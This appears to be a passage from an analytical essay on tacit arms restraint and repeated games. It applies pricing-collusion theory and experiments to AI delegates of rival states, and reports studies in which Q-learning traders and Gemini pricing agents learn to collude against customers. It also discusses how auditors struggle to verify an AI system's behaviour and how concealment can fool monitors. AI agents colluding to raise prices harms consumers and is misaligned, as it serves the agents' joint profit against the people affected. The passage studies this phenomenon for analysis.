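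Private monitoring makes punishment hard to recognise. Suppose one state's analysts wrongly conclude that a rival has exceeded a tacit limit on missiles, and the state builds more of its own in reply. The rival knows it has kept to the limit and sees only the new missiles. It cannot tell whether they are punishment for a supposed breach or a breach themselves, and if it builds more in response, it seems to confirm the analysts' mistake.

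### Price wars that nobody started

Noise can disrupt collusion even when every firm sees the same signal. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that each choose how much to produce and observe only the market price. A low price may mean that a rival has produced too much or that customers happened to buy less. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it falls below that level, they all switch for a fixed time to the output that maximises each one's profit in a single round, then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely.

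The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (D = 5 for cheating alone, C = 3 for mutual restraint, P = 1 for mutual punishment) show how much noise such an arrangement can bear. Write q for the chance of a false alarm in a round when both sides hold back, q′ for the chance of an alarm when one of them cheats, and n for the number of rounds of punishment that follow an alarm. If V is the total discounted payoff from restraint, with the price wars included, an alarm costs each side

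L × (V − P/(1 − δ)), where L = δ(1 − δⁿ).

Solving for V gives V − P/(1 − δ) = (C − P)/(1 − δ + qL). Cheating once gains D − C and raises the chance of an alarm by q′ − q, so restraint pays if

D − C ≤ (q′ − q) × L × (C − P)/(1 − δ + qL).

Here D − C and C − P are both 2, and the condition simplifies to

(q′ − 2q) × L ≥ 1 − δ.

With perfect monitoring (q = 0, q′ = 1) and endless punishment, this reduces to the earlier threshold of δ ≥ 0.5. Now suppose that δ = 0.9 and that an alarm follows cheating half the time and honest play one time in twenty. Four rounds of punishment are then enough to deter cheating, but the two sides spend about a sixth of their time punishing each other even though neither ever cheats. If honest play sets off an alarm one time in five, no punishment is long enough to deter cheating at this discount factor. At one time in four, no punishment deters cheating however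 patient the two sides are, because an alarm is then only twice as likely after cheating as after honest play.

Green and Porter point out that firms must fight these price wars even though everyone knows the low price came from weak demand, since each firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to cheat. If firms ignored low prices, any of them could overproduce without risk, and the restraint would collapse. In this model, recurring price wars keep collusion going, though economists had tended to read them as a sign that it was failing. For a hypothetical industry with numbers close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, the model implies a price war about once a year, each lasting ten weeks.

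The railways could survive ten weeks of low freight rates. A state using the same strategy would have to arm against, sanction or strike a rival that had probably complied, and then stop on schedule. Any missiles it built during the punishment would remain afterwards. Everyone would also have to know the trigger level and the length of the punishment. Green and Porter allow that firms could arrive at both without talking, but find it more natural to assume an explicit agreement, which the rail cartel had and tacitly colluding rivals would lack.

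### Learning with less information

Simple programs can nevertheless learn something like a trigger strategy without any agreement. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a financial market in which a few Q-learning programs have inside knowledge of what an asset is worth. Each has an incentive to trade heavily on that knowledge, but heavy trading moves the price and reduces what all of them can earn, so they earn more together if they all trade cautiously. No program can observe another's orders, only the last price and the asset's true value at the time. A price that moved a long way with the value suggests that somebody traded heavily, but other traders buy and sell at random, which makes this evidence less reliable.

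When there is little random trading, the programs come to rely on price movements as evidence. At first they all learn to trade heavily, because that pays well against rivals who are still choosing at random. Once they all do it, profits shrink. By exploring occasionally, they then learn that cautious trading pays better, but only after a period when the price moved moderately. Cautious trading in turn keeps price movements moderate, so the pattern sustains itself. After a large price movement, heavy trading is still the best choice, so all the programs return to it for a while, which works as a punishment.

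With a lot of random trading, the programs can no longer connect the price with what their rivals did, and this mechanism breaks down. They still earn more than the competitive profit because they all make the same mistake in learning. A 2024 version of the paper by Dou and colleagues explains how this mistake arises. Suppose a program tries buying heavily on good news. If the random traders happen to buy at the same moment, they drive up the price and the program loses money. It then gives heavy buying a low value and seldom tries it again, so the bad luck is never averaged out. If the random traders sell instead, the program makes a large profit, tries again and soon corrects its estimate. The programs become too cautious because only bad luck has a lasting effect on what they learn.

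The punishment mechanism needs many investors who trade on the price and ignore news about the asset, as well as little random trading. Without those investors, anyone with inside knowledge has to trade cautiously to avoid giving it away, and traders can learn little from the price about who is cheating, even if there is hardly any random trading.

When the programs can't monitor each other's prices, they still avoid undercutting each other but would no longer punish a rival that did. This is again spurious collusion, and according to the 2024 version, it depends on all the programs being equally naive.

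Language model agents allow a more direct test, since an experimenter can hide the rival's prices from them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) first compares two ways of using Gemini 3 Flash in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. In the first, the model set a price every period after reading a full record of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices. When two such agents competed, customers got only 15 per cent of the gains from trade. In the second, the model never saw its rival's prices. It read a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 periods and gave probabilities for 21 possible prices instead of choosing one. When two of these agents competed, customers got 95 per cent of the gains.

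The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the researchers returned to the market that Calvano and colleagues had used and changed the components separately. The table shows the average price over five runs, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the joint monopoly price.

| What the agents received | Price |
|---|---|
| Full record, rival's prices visible | 0.97 |
| Full record, rival's prices hidden | 0.56 |
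| Summary, rival's prices visible | 0.53 |
| Summary, rival's prices hidden | 0.31 |
| Summary, rival's prices hidden, probabilities instead of a price, one decision every 50 periods | 0.14 |

Hiding the rival's prices lowered the index by 0.41 when the agents had a full record and by 0.22 when they had a summary. The first figure is uncertain, since the five runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. When the agents had the full record and saw their rival's prices, neither asking them for probabilities instead of a single price nor making them decide less often lowered prices. Most of the difference between the two set-ups therefore comes from what the agents know, and the form of the record matters about as much as the rival's prices. The summary groups results by the agent's own price, so it loses most of the order in which the two sellers moved, and an agent can hardly recognise retaliation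 without knowing who moved first.

The agents' notes changed in the same way. With a full record and visible prices, 96 to 99 per cent of the notes mentioned the rival's responses, price wars or similar matters, compared with 3 to 6 per cent with a summary and hidden prices. Bichler and colleagues treat such notes as evidence of how the agents behave, but do not assume that they reveal the model's actual reasoning.

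Hiding prices did not always restore competition. When an agent with the full record faced one that saw only a summary, the market price settled near the ceiling of 0.36 if both could see each other's prices. If the second agent could not see the first's prices, prices moved in cycles and averaged about 0.26, still far above the competitive range, whose upper end was near 0.13. The second agent could tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable. These were single runs, so they show only that this can happen.

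Seeing a rival's prices shows whether it is cheating, but it also shows how to take advantage of it, which can make competition fiercer. Conventional learning rules that used those prices to calculate what every other price would have earned reached the competitive range within 10,000 periods when they played each other. Rules without that information took about 600,000 periods at the midpoint. When one of the better-informed rules, coin betting, played against a language model agent that was keeping its price high, it stayed just below the agent's price and took 71 per cent of the profit, until the agent abandoned its high price and both prices fell.

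### What inspectors can learn

Arms control has the same difficulty in a more dangerous form. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom limit their arms because inspectors who can find forbidden weapons can also find out how to attack the state they are inspecting. On this account, the fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why limits are so rare, since a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

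Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, the first state can pay a cost k to arm and succeeds with probability λ. If it tries and fails, the second state detects the attempt with probability τ. A deal that relies on this detection can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

S is what both sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the first state could expect from a conflict once it had armed, and V is what it gets if the deal collapses. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, since cheating is discovered either when the new weapons appear or when the other side detects the attempt. The faster a state can arm and the more it would gain, the better the detection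 has to be.

A state can raise τ by admitting inspectors, but this also raises A(τ), the value to the other side of attacking or arming with the help of what its inspectors have learned. A deal with inspections must meet a condition like the first and also

1 + δA(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The two states divide something worth 1 in each period, so the right-hand side is the total they can share. The left-hand side is the sum of what each state could get by openly breaking the deal. The inspecting state would break it by exploiting what it has learned, and the other by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the left-hand side is larger, no division keeps both states in the deal.

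The first condition sets a minimum level of openness, and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection scheme can satisfy both. If openness gave the inspecting side no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix extends the main results to two states that can both arm.

Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Inspectors had to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his domestic opponents. Most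 of the obstruction took place at sites connected to his safety, and American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without agreeing to inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Limits on aircraft and armies were harder to check, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked, as the Allies had done in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit them for fear of revealing how few supplies it had. Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the SALT I negotiations succeeded later, once satellites could count missiles in fixed silos. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered mobile launchers,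 which satellites could miss, so it needed inspectors. The two sides gave up on inspections anywhere at any time and settled on narrower ones. At a missile factory, for instance, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

These cases support the theory well, particularly the contrast between ships and aircraft, which the same governments treated differently at the same conferences. Other scholars blame domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a treaty only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous for the other side. The Iraqi case is less clear than they suggest. They argue that the war would not have happened without this trade-off, but a United States that was already trying to overthrow Saddam might not have been satisfied with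 proof that he had disarmed.

Tacit restraint is even more limited. Inspections require an agreement. Without one, and unless a state chooses to display its forces, rivals can limit only what they can observe for themselves. Historically, that has meant large, slow and distinctive things such as battleships and missile silos.

### Data centres and software

AI capabilities fit this pattern only in part. A large data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build. It also needs a great deal of power and cooling, and satellites can photograph it. Two rivals could probably keep a rough count of each other's largest sites without inspectors, and each could perhaps hold back from building more as long as the other also held back.

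The count would be weak evidence of what the computers were doing. The same chips can train a model to design medicines or to find weaknesses in a rival's networks. Better algorithms can increase what a data centre achieves without changing anything visible from outside, and a state can copy a finished model to other sites far faster than it could build a ship. In terms of the first condition, λ is high and τ is low. Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than equally powerful warships, because cyber weapons are not large physical objects that look different from civilian ones.

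Inspectors could raise τ by examining the code, the training data and the model itself. But these are also what a rival would most like to steal, and a close look at a military system could show how to defeat it. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes the general problem as how adversaries can prove compliance without making themselves more vulnerable to espionage.

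The missile factory suggests a way round this. A device at a data centre might report how much computing a training run used, or confirm that the chips were doing only permitted work, without revealing anything else. Both sides would have to trust the device, and it would not detect work at undeclared sites. A neutral inspectorate could do a similar job, but the Iraqi case shows that an intelligence service can infiltrate one.

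An AI delegate raises a further problem, because a rival would want to know how it will behave as well as what it can do. Since the same model priced so differently in different set-ups, Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit has to cover the whole system in use, including its memory and the information it receives. Proving which model a state was using would therefore show little about its delegate's restraint, and the state could change the rest of the system soon after an inspection.

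### Better sensors and better hiding

States may well find it easier to watch each other in future. Most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century, and Coe and Vaynman suspect that satellite images and intercepted communications made many of them possible. AI could make this kind of monitoring more thorough. Analysts can study only some of the images a satellite sends back, while software could go through all of them and compare them with shipping records, electricity use and equipment purchases. If states could do this from outside each other's borders, they would need fewer inspectors, and unspoken limits could cover more than ships and silos. Commercial satellites might also help by giving both sides the same pictures, which would be closer to the public signal that Green and Porter's firms rely on.

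But a state that knows how its rival is watching can adapt. Missile crews moved their launchers at night to escape satellites. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq concealed how far its nuclear programme had advanced. It kept hiding things after the war, and outsiders learned of much of this only because Saddam's son-in-law defected. By 2002 American analysts thought Iraq was so good at concealment that the lack of evidence did little to reassure them. AI would also help the side that hides, for instance by planning decoys or producing false records in bulk to mislead the other side's software.

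More sensitive detection also brings more false alarms unless the analysis gets better at telling cheating from compliance. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms. They say that a modest number would not change their results much, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the number grows, because a state may be punished even if it complies. The calculation above depended on how much likelier an alarm was when someone had cheated. A system that doubled both its detections and its false alarms would make restraint somewhat likelier, but could not sustain it where false alarms were already half as common as true ones.

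Even when a state correctly detects an attack, it may not know who is responsible. Firms in Green and Porter's market do not need to identify the cheater, because a price war hurts every seller and they have no means of singling one out. A state whose networks have been attacked has to choose whom to punish, and the attacker may have worked through computers in a third country or copied another group's methods. Retaliating against the wrong state harms a rival that was holding back and leaves the attacker unpunished, but waiting for certainty gives the attacker more time.

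## Whether frequent interaction and fast retaliation help

A seller that undercuts its rival profits only until the rival responds. The extra profit lasts a day if sellers can change their prices daily, but a year if they can change them only annually, and the threatened price war then has to outweigh a much larger sum. A state that breaks a tacit limit likewise gains only until its rival responds, so AI delegates that answer a breach sooner ought to make restraint easier.

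The discount factor captures this effect. For a player that discounts the future at a yearly rate r and moves every h years, δ = e^(−rh). A rate of 5 per cent gives these values:

| Time between moves | δ |
|---|---|
| One day | 0.9999 |
| One month | 0.996 |
| One year | 0.95 |
| Five years | 0.78 |
| Fifteen years | 0.47 |

With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma (5 for cheating alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual punishment), restraint requires a δ of at least 0.5. At an annual discount rate of 5 per cent, moves can then be almost 14 years apart. If the payoff for cheating alone were 21 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 0.9 and the limit would fall to about two years. A leader who expects to lose office soon might discount at 20 per cent, which cuts the first limit to three and a half years and the second to six months.

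Speed therefore matters most where responses take years. With monthly moves and a rate of 5 per cent, permanent punishment already deters any breach that gains less than about 240 times what a month of punishment costs. Going from months to seconds adds very little to this. (An attack that cripples the victim may gain more, but that is a gain which a faster response cannot shrink.)

There is good experimental evidence that speed helps players cooperate when they can see each other's moves. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, cite an experiment by Friedman and Oprea in which people played a prisoner's dilemma of limited length. The median rate of cooperation reached 90 per cent when players could change their moves almost continuously, and was close to zero when they could change them only once. A player who cheats a moment before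 the other gains almost nothing if the other can reply at once. Players then have little reason to cheat first, even though reasoning back from the last round would predict cheating throughout a game that has an end.

### When faster responses make restraint harder

In the pricing experiments and in Friedman and Oprea's work, players can see each other's moves. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) examines what happens when they can't. It compares the effects of a lower interest rate, a shorter period between moves and a shorter delay before information arrives. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but once the rate is low, shortening the period or the delay makes less cooperation possible.

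Suppose two rivals watch a noisy indicator that both can see, such as a market price, and punish each other when it looks suspicious. If one of them cheats for a year, the indicator's yearly average shifts by three times the typical size of its random variation (three standard deviations). The rivals can review the indicator once a year or once a day. Either way, they set the threshold for punishment so that 5 per cent of reviews trigger it when both are honest.

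| | Yearly review | Daily review | Daily review, stricter alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if both are honest | 5% | 5% | 0.014% |
| Chance of an alarm if one cheats | 91% | 6.8% | 0.025% |
| False alarms | One in 20 years | 18 a year | One in 20 years |

With yearly reviews, the payoffs above and an interest rate of 5 per cent, two years of punishment after each alarm is enough to deter cheating. The rivals then spend about one year in eleven punishing each other by mistake, which is bearable.

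Daily reviews at the same false-alarm rate cannot deter cheating. As the last section showed, with these payoffs a punishment can deter cheating only if an alarm is more than twice as likely after cheating as after honest play, and here it is only about 1.4 times as likely. A stricter alarm cuts false alarms back to one in 20 years, but it has only a 9 per cent chance of catching a rival that cheats every day for a year. An extremely strict alarm is more than twice as likely to go off after cheating as after honest play, but it goes off too rarely to deter cheating.

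The yearly review pools the same daily data. Over 365 days, the effect of cheating adds up to 365 times its daily size. The random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only about 19-fold, the square root of 365. Players who act on each day's figure separately lose this advantage.

Fast players would not simply wait for the yearly average. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, using two firms that plan to hold their output steady for two periods and then judge each other on the average price. If the price in the first period is high, a price war has become unlikely, and a firm can safely produce more in the second. If it is low, the firm can cut back to avert the war. Because it can correct matters later, each firm produces more in the first period too. Each also expects its rival to help by cutting back,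 so it keeps the whole profit from overproducing and bears only part of the cost of correcting it. Flexibility harms the firms because of this last effect, since a firm on its own could only gain from being free to adjust.

Their theorem, published in 2007, is that collusion becomes impossible as the time between moves shrinks to zero. It applies to two firms that sell identical goods and choose quantities rather than prices. Neither sees the other's output, only a market price that depends on their total output and on random noise. Information arrives continuously, in many small movements, with no sudden event that reveals cheating. Both firms can adjust output quickly, and both base decisions on past prices without deliberately randomising. Under these conditions, the most the firms can earn falls to the competitive profit, even if they treat each other unequally or compensate each other.

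The proof compares how fast two quantities shrink as periods get shorter. The gain from cheating for one period is proportional to the period's length, h, so deterrence only requires that cheating raise the chance of punishment by an amount proportional to h. But if the trigger for punishment is sensitive enough to do that, the probability of setting it off by mistake in each period falls only about as fast as the square root of h. Since there are 1/h periods in a year, making moves four times as frequent roughly doubles the number of mistaken price wars a year.

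This effect matters even when moves are far from continuous. In a numerical example with an interest rate of 10 per cent, Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that the scope for collusion shrinks as firms move more often than once a year. At 100 moves a year, collusion can raise profit by at most 1.5 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 12.5 per cent under a full monopoly. Very infrequent moves also hurt collusion, because a firm can profit from cheating for too long before its rivals respond, so the best frequency for collusion lies in between.

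The makers of lysine, an amino acid, had a similar problem. Their cartel first tried to police itself by setting a target price and watching the market price. Prices fell, and the other members blamed ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but they could not tell from the price who was responsible. They then had their trade association collect each company's output every month, and a company that had sold more than its share would have to buy from those that had sold less. This arrangement required an explicit agreement, and Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that it replaced continuous information about the total with monthly information about each firm.

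### Sudden events and identifiable cheaters

The result changes if the evidence of cheating comes from sudden, informative events. *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) gives an example in which two business partners each decide whether to work hard. If both do, each earns 2 per unit of time, while a partner who shirks alone earns 4. Costly breakdowns happen at a rate of 0.25 when both work and 3.25 when one shirks. If every breakdown triggers a punishment that costs each partner two-thirds of a unit, a partner gains nothing by shirking, and partners who both work each lose only about 0.17 per unit of time (0.25 × 2/3) to mistaken punishments. Faster decisions do no harm here because a breakdown is equally strong evidence of shirking whether the partners review their work every day or every minute.

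It is different when the players learn from good news, such as winning a client, which happens more often when both partners work. They can then punish only a lack of good news, which means almost nothing over a short period. Pearce and colleagues showed that in this case, if both players have to be punished alike, frequent moves rule out cooperation. Between rival states, a missile test or the discovery of a hidden factory is bad news in this sense, while the public destruction of an old missile is good news. A day on which a rival destroys no missiles is hardly a reason to retaliate.

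Even continuous, noisy information can support restraint if players can shift benefits from the suspected cheater to the other side, since a mistake then hurts the pair much less than a price war would. This fails in a market for identical goods because firms cannot tell from the price who overproduced. Two rival states are better placed because each knows what it has done and gathers evidence about the other separately, so the impossibility theorem does not carry over to them directly. A suspected state could let its rival deploy a few extra missiles without responding. But it would have to know that it was suspected and accept a disadvantage for something it may not have done. Rivals seem unlikely to settle on such a practice without talking.

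Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, put speed, patience and information into one framework. They prove that in any equilibrium

gain from cheating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probabilities of the signals that follow it. The bound includes payoff variance because rewards and punishments can influence a player only if its payoff varies. The bound applies whether the players see the same signals or different ones, and would apply even if a neutral mediator collected all the signals and advised both sides.

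In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both show restraint and 0 if both cheat, and the signal of each player's move is correct with probability π. Detectability is then (2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)). At δ = 0.9, the upper bound on the players' average payoff is 0.997 if the signals are right 90 per cent of the time and 0.87 if they are right 60 per cent.

Whether cooperation is possible depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ. Cooperation is impossible when this ratio is very small. A very large ratio makes it possible, at least if both players see the same signals and these distinguish one player's conduct from the other's. For short periods, 1 − δ is about rh, so halving the period roughly halves 1 − δ. If evidence builds up at a steady rate, halving the period also halves the detectability of a single breach, so the ratio stays the same. Better sensors and greater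 patience raise the ratio, but reacting faster to evidence that arrives at the same rate does not.

Very frequent moves are therefore an edge case, and the outcome depends on the details. Sugaya and Wolitzky analyse a case in which each player's conduct produces its own public signal. For both players to get 90 per cent of the full benefit of cooperation, the ratio must be at least 2, and a ratio of about 340 is certainly enough. These results don't settle whether a ratio in between is enough. Cooperation can therefore survive fast play in this case, although it can't among firms that see only a common price.

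### A laboratory test

Bigoni and colleagues note that the main textbooks say frequent interaction helps collusion regardless of what the firms can observe, and they cite the European Commission report by Ivaldi and colleagues among other works. They tested the more complicated prediction at Tilburg University. In each of 18 sessions, 16 people each played seven games of uncertain length in changing pairs. In every period each player produced 3 or 4 units and saw only the price, which was 12 minus total output, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1.3. Each player's expected profit was 2 if both produced 3, and 0 if both produced 4. If only one produced 4, that player could expect to earn 4 and the other to lose 1.

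The experimenters varied how long players had to keep their output fixed. They chose the numbers so that, in theory, collusion could survive if output stayed fixed for two periods but not for one or three. In half the sessions, paired players could also chat for two minutes before each game.

| Output fixed for | Cooperation without chat | Cooperation with chat | Initial cooperation with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
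| 1 period | 28% | 70% | 2.9 periods |
| 2 periods | 24% | 74% | 5.9 periods |
| 3 periods | 23% | 66% | 3.1 periods |

Without the chat, cooperation was low at every speed and did not differ significantly between them. With the chat, there was weak evidence of the predicted pattern. The raw cooperation rates did not differ significantly, but games in the middle condition happened to last longer, and cooperation tends to decline over a long game. After adjusting for game length, cooperation was 11 percentage points lower with fast moves and 13 points lower with slow moves than in the middle condition. Initial cooperation also lasted longest in the middle condition, but its lead over the fast condition was not statistically significant after the same adjustment.

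In their chats, players seemed to understand the danger of reacting too quickly. With fast moves, 18.5 per cent of the conversations included a request or promise to be lenient after a low price, compared with 9.5 per cent in the middle condition and 4.8 per cent with slow moves. In the fast and middle conditions, pairs who had discussed leniency cooperated for longer.

The sessions without chat are the relevant ones for tacit restraint, and in them players failed to cooperate even where theory allowed it. Two minutes of conversation affected cooperation far more than any change in speed did, and increased it even in the two conditions where theory ruled it out. The players were students with a few euros at stake, and the three speeds were not far apart, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect of speed might be when moves are a thousand times faster.

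### How long a period is between states

For states, the length of a period depends on what they are competing over. In building forces, it is usually years. What matters is how long a cheater has an advantage that its rival has not yet answered:

rival's time to notice + rival's time to decide + rival's building time − cheater's building time.

Suppose both states need four years to build a new missile force. If one cheats, its rival takes a year to notice and six months to decide on a reply, so the cheater's advantage lasts 18 months. If AI delegates cut noticing and deciding to a month in all, the advantage lasts a month. The four-year construction time doesn't affect the length of the advantage, because both sides build equally fast. If the rival has fewer factories and needs six years, the cheater will be ahead for at least two years, however quickly the rival's delegate reacts.

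Delegates could shorten the first two terms by sorting through intelligence faster and preparing replies in advance. They would help less when a programme leaves no trace, or when a parliament votes on the defence budget once a year and allies expect to be consulted. A government may also hesitate to start an expensive build-up on the advice of software. It could respond sooner by other means, such as sanctions or moving forces it already has, if those would hurt the rival enough.

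Slow construction has its own advantage because it lets a rival pool months of evidence before deciding how to respond. A state cannot build a missile force and dismantle it between one satellite pass and the next. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that the scope for collusion depends on whichever happens less often, players' moves or the arrival of new information. When moves take years, a delegate can watch continuously without any of the harm that fast play causes, so faster delegates would probably help with forces of this kind.

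Naval patrols and encounters between military aircraft have a period of days. An aircraft that comes unusually close may be carrying out an order, or its pilot may have misjudged the distance, and the other side can seldom tell which from one encounter. It can send its own aircraft closer the next day. Delegates could shorten the period to minutes, but δ is already about 0.9999 with daily moves, so this would add almost nothing to patience. It would add more decisions, each based on less evidence. Some incidents, such as one aircraft firing on another, are clear enough to justify a quick reply, and in those cases speed does little harm.

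In computer networks, software can attack and respond within a second, but the whole cycle often takes much longer. An intruder may prepare for months, and the victim may need weeks to discover the intrusion and identify who was behind it. AI could shorten all of these stages. False alarms are most dangerous in this setting, and they make fast retaliation much riskier than fast defence. A system that reviewed its evidence every second, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, would raise 4,320 false alarms a day. If it responded by blocking some traffic, the mistakes would only be a nuisance, because blocking traffic does not punish a rival. If it struck back, even a tiny fraction of them could start a cycle of retaliation.

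States also seldom act at the same time, unlike the sellers in most of the pricing simulations. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* reports that collusion emerges less easily when programs change their prices at different moments, and that a rival can deliberately exploit the timing. In a suggestive case, the government of Western Australia made petrol stations set their prices for a full day at a time. The paper says most scholars think this increased prices and tacit collusion, although the Australian competition authority disputed it. The rule also made every station's price public, so slower, synchronised pricing was not the only change.

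### Whether rivals would choose the right speed

Rivals with noisy information would do best to watch constantly, answer unmistakable breaches at once and otherwise retaliate only on evidence gathered over a long period. A government could build a delegate to do this, which gives it an advantage over firms that cannot trust themselves to wait for that evidence. But its rival would have to believe that the delegate worked this way. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that if firms can observe how quickly each has chosen to make decisions, they do best to settle on an intermediate speed. If they choose in secret, each picks the fastest speed available, because a firm always benefits from being able to react early, and together these choices destroy the collusion. A delegate's decision speed is a software setting, which a rival state can hardly inspect.

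In the 2007 model, even very fast firms can collude if an independent agency publishes a survey of the industry at regular intervals, because they can ignore the daily price and act only on the survey. A trusted yearly count of two rival states' forces could help them maintain restraint in the same way. This would be of little use in cyber operations, where there is nothing comparable to count.

Faster delegates would therefore help restraint most when a breach is obvious but would otherwise go unanswered for years. They would do the most harm if they could retaliate within seconds, months before the evidence became convincing, and cyber operations come closest to this case.

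## When an attack removes the victim's power to retaliate

A seller that loses its customers to a cheaper rival can cut its own price the next day, because it still has its goods and its shop. A state may come out of a surprise attack unable to retaliate, with its missiles destroyed and its government unable to give orders. Tacit collusion depends on the threat of retaliation, so this is the most serious objection to drawing conclusions about states from pricing algorithms, none of which could destroy its rival's ability to retaliate.

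The political scientist Charles Lipson raised a related difficulty in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), which explains why states cooperate more readily over trade than over arms. Both can take the form of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Lipson argued that a betrayal in security can do grave damage at once, which also makes poor monitoring more dangerous. A state whose partner raises a tariff, by contrast, loses some exports and can respond in kind.

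### A first strike in the repeated game

The earlier example can show how much this matters. As before, each side gets 3 per period from mutual restraint, 5 in a period when it cheats alone and 1 per period from mutual punishment. Now let cheating be a first strike that disarms the rival with probability q. If the strike succeeds, the attacker gets 4 in every later period. If it fails, the rival retaliates and both get 1 from then on. The attacker can expect

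5 + δ[4q + (1 − q)]/(1 − δ) = 5 + δ(1 + 3q)/(1 − δ),

while a state that keeps holding back gets 3/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that restraint is worth keeping when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ(1 + 3q),

which gives

δ ≥ 2/(4 − 3q).

| Chance that a first strike disarms the rival (q) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint | Longest time between moves, at 5 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 14 years |
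| 0.25 | 0.62 | 9.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 1.9 years |
| 0.65 | 0.98 | 6 months |
| 2/3 or more | None | None |

At q = 2/3, an attacker can expect an average of 3 in each later period, the same as from restraint, plus the extra gain from the first period. Faster interaction cannot make restraint the better choice here. A quick reply shortens the first period and so reduces the attacker's gain of 2, but a victorious attacker still receives 4 in each later period. Even an AI delegate that can retaliate within a second cannot do so if the attack has destroyed the weapons it would use.

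The result also depends on how much a victory is worth. If the winner got only 2.5 per period, perhaps because conquered land is expensive to hold, a patient state would prefer peace even if its first strike were certain to succeed.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Fearon argues that no amount of repetition makes cooperation possible here, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may not survive to retaliate. In the example above, q would be close to 1 for the gunslingers. Repetition can still sustain cooperation when q is below 2/3, so their problem arises only when the first-strike advantage is large.

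Fearon also calculates how large the advantage must be when two states could share whatever they are disputing. Suppose a state wins with probability p₁ if it attacks and p₂ if its rival attacks first, and that war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂, measured as shares of the prize. No division is safe from attack if

p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂.

If the side that attacks wins 60 per cent of the time and war costs each side 5 per cent of the prize, each needs at least 55 per cent of the prize to stay at peace, and they cannot both have that much. If war costs each side 15 per cent, each needs only 45 per cent, so a division that keeps both at peace is possible.

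Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains real wars. The leaders of 1914 believed that attacking gave them an advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that July. He finds it more plausible that such an advantage leaves fewer settlements that both sides would keep, which makes any other quarrel more dangerous.

### Attacking from greed and from fear

In the example, a state attacks because it expects to gain. It might also attack because it thinks its rival is about to. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) separates these motives. In each period of its model, two armed groups choose between peace and a surprise attack. If both choose peace, they enjoy its benefits and go on to the next period. Any attack starts a war. A side that attacks a peaceful rival gets F in total, its victim gets S, and each side gets W if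 both attack at once, where F > W > S. If V is the value of lasting peace, F − V measures greed (the predatory motive) and W − S measures fear (the preemptive motive).

When both sides know exactly what peace is worth, only greed matters. Neither side expects an attack, so how much a victim would suffer makes no difference. Peace can last as long as V is at least as large as F, which is another form of the textbook condition for collusion.

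Now suppose that each side makes its own estimate of what peace is worth, and that the two estimates are very accurate but differ slightly. A side whose estimate only just favours peace has to consider that its rival's may be a little lower, in which case the rival will attack. The rival has the same worry. Between equally armed rivals, peace then survives only if

V − F > W − S.

The condition means that peace is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is equally likely to attack or stay peaceful. That side can expect (V + S)/2 from peace and (F + W)/2 from attacking. The condition does not become easier to meet as the estimates become more accurate, so even a tiny amount of doubt has a large effect.

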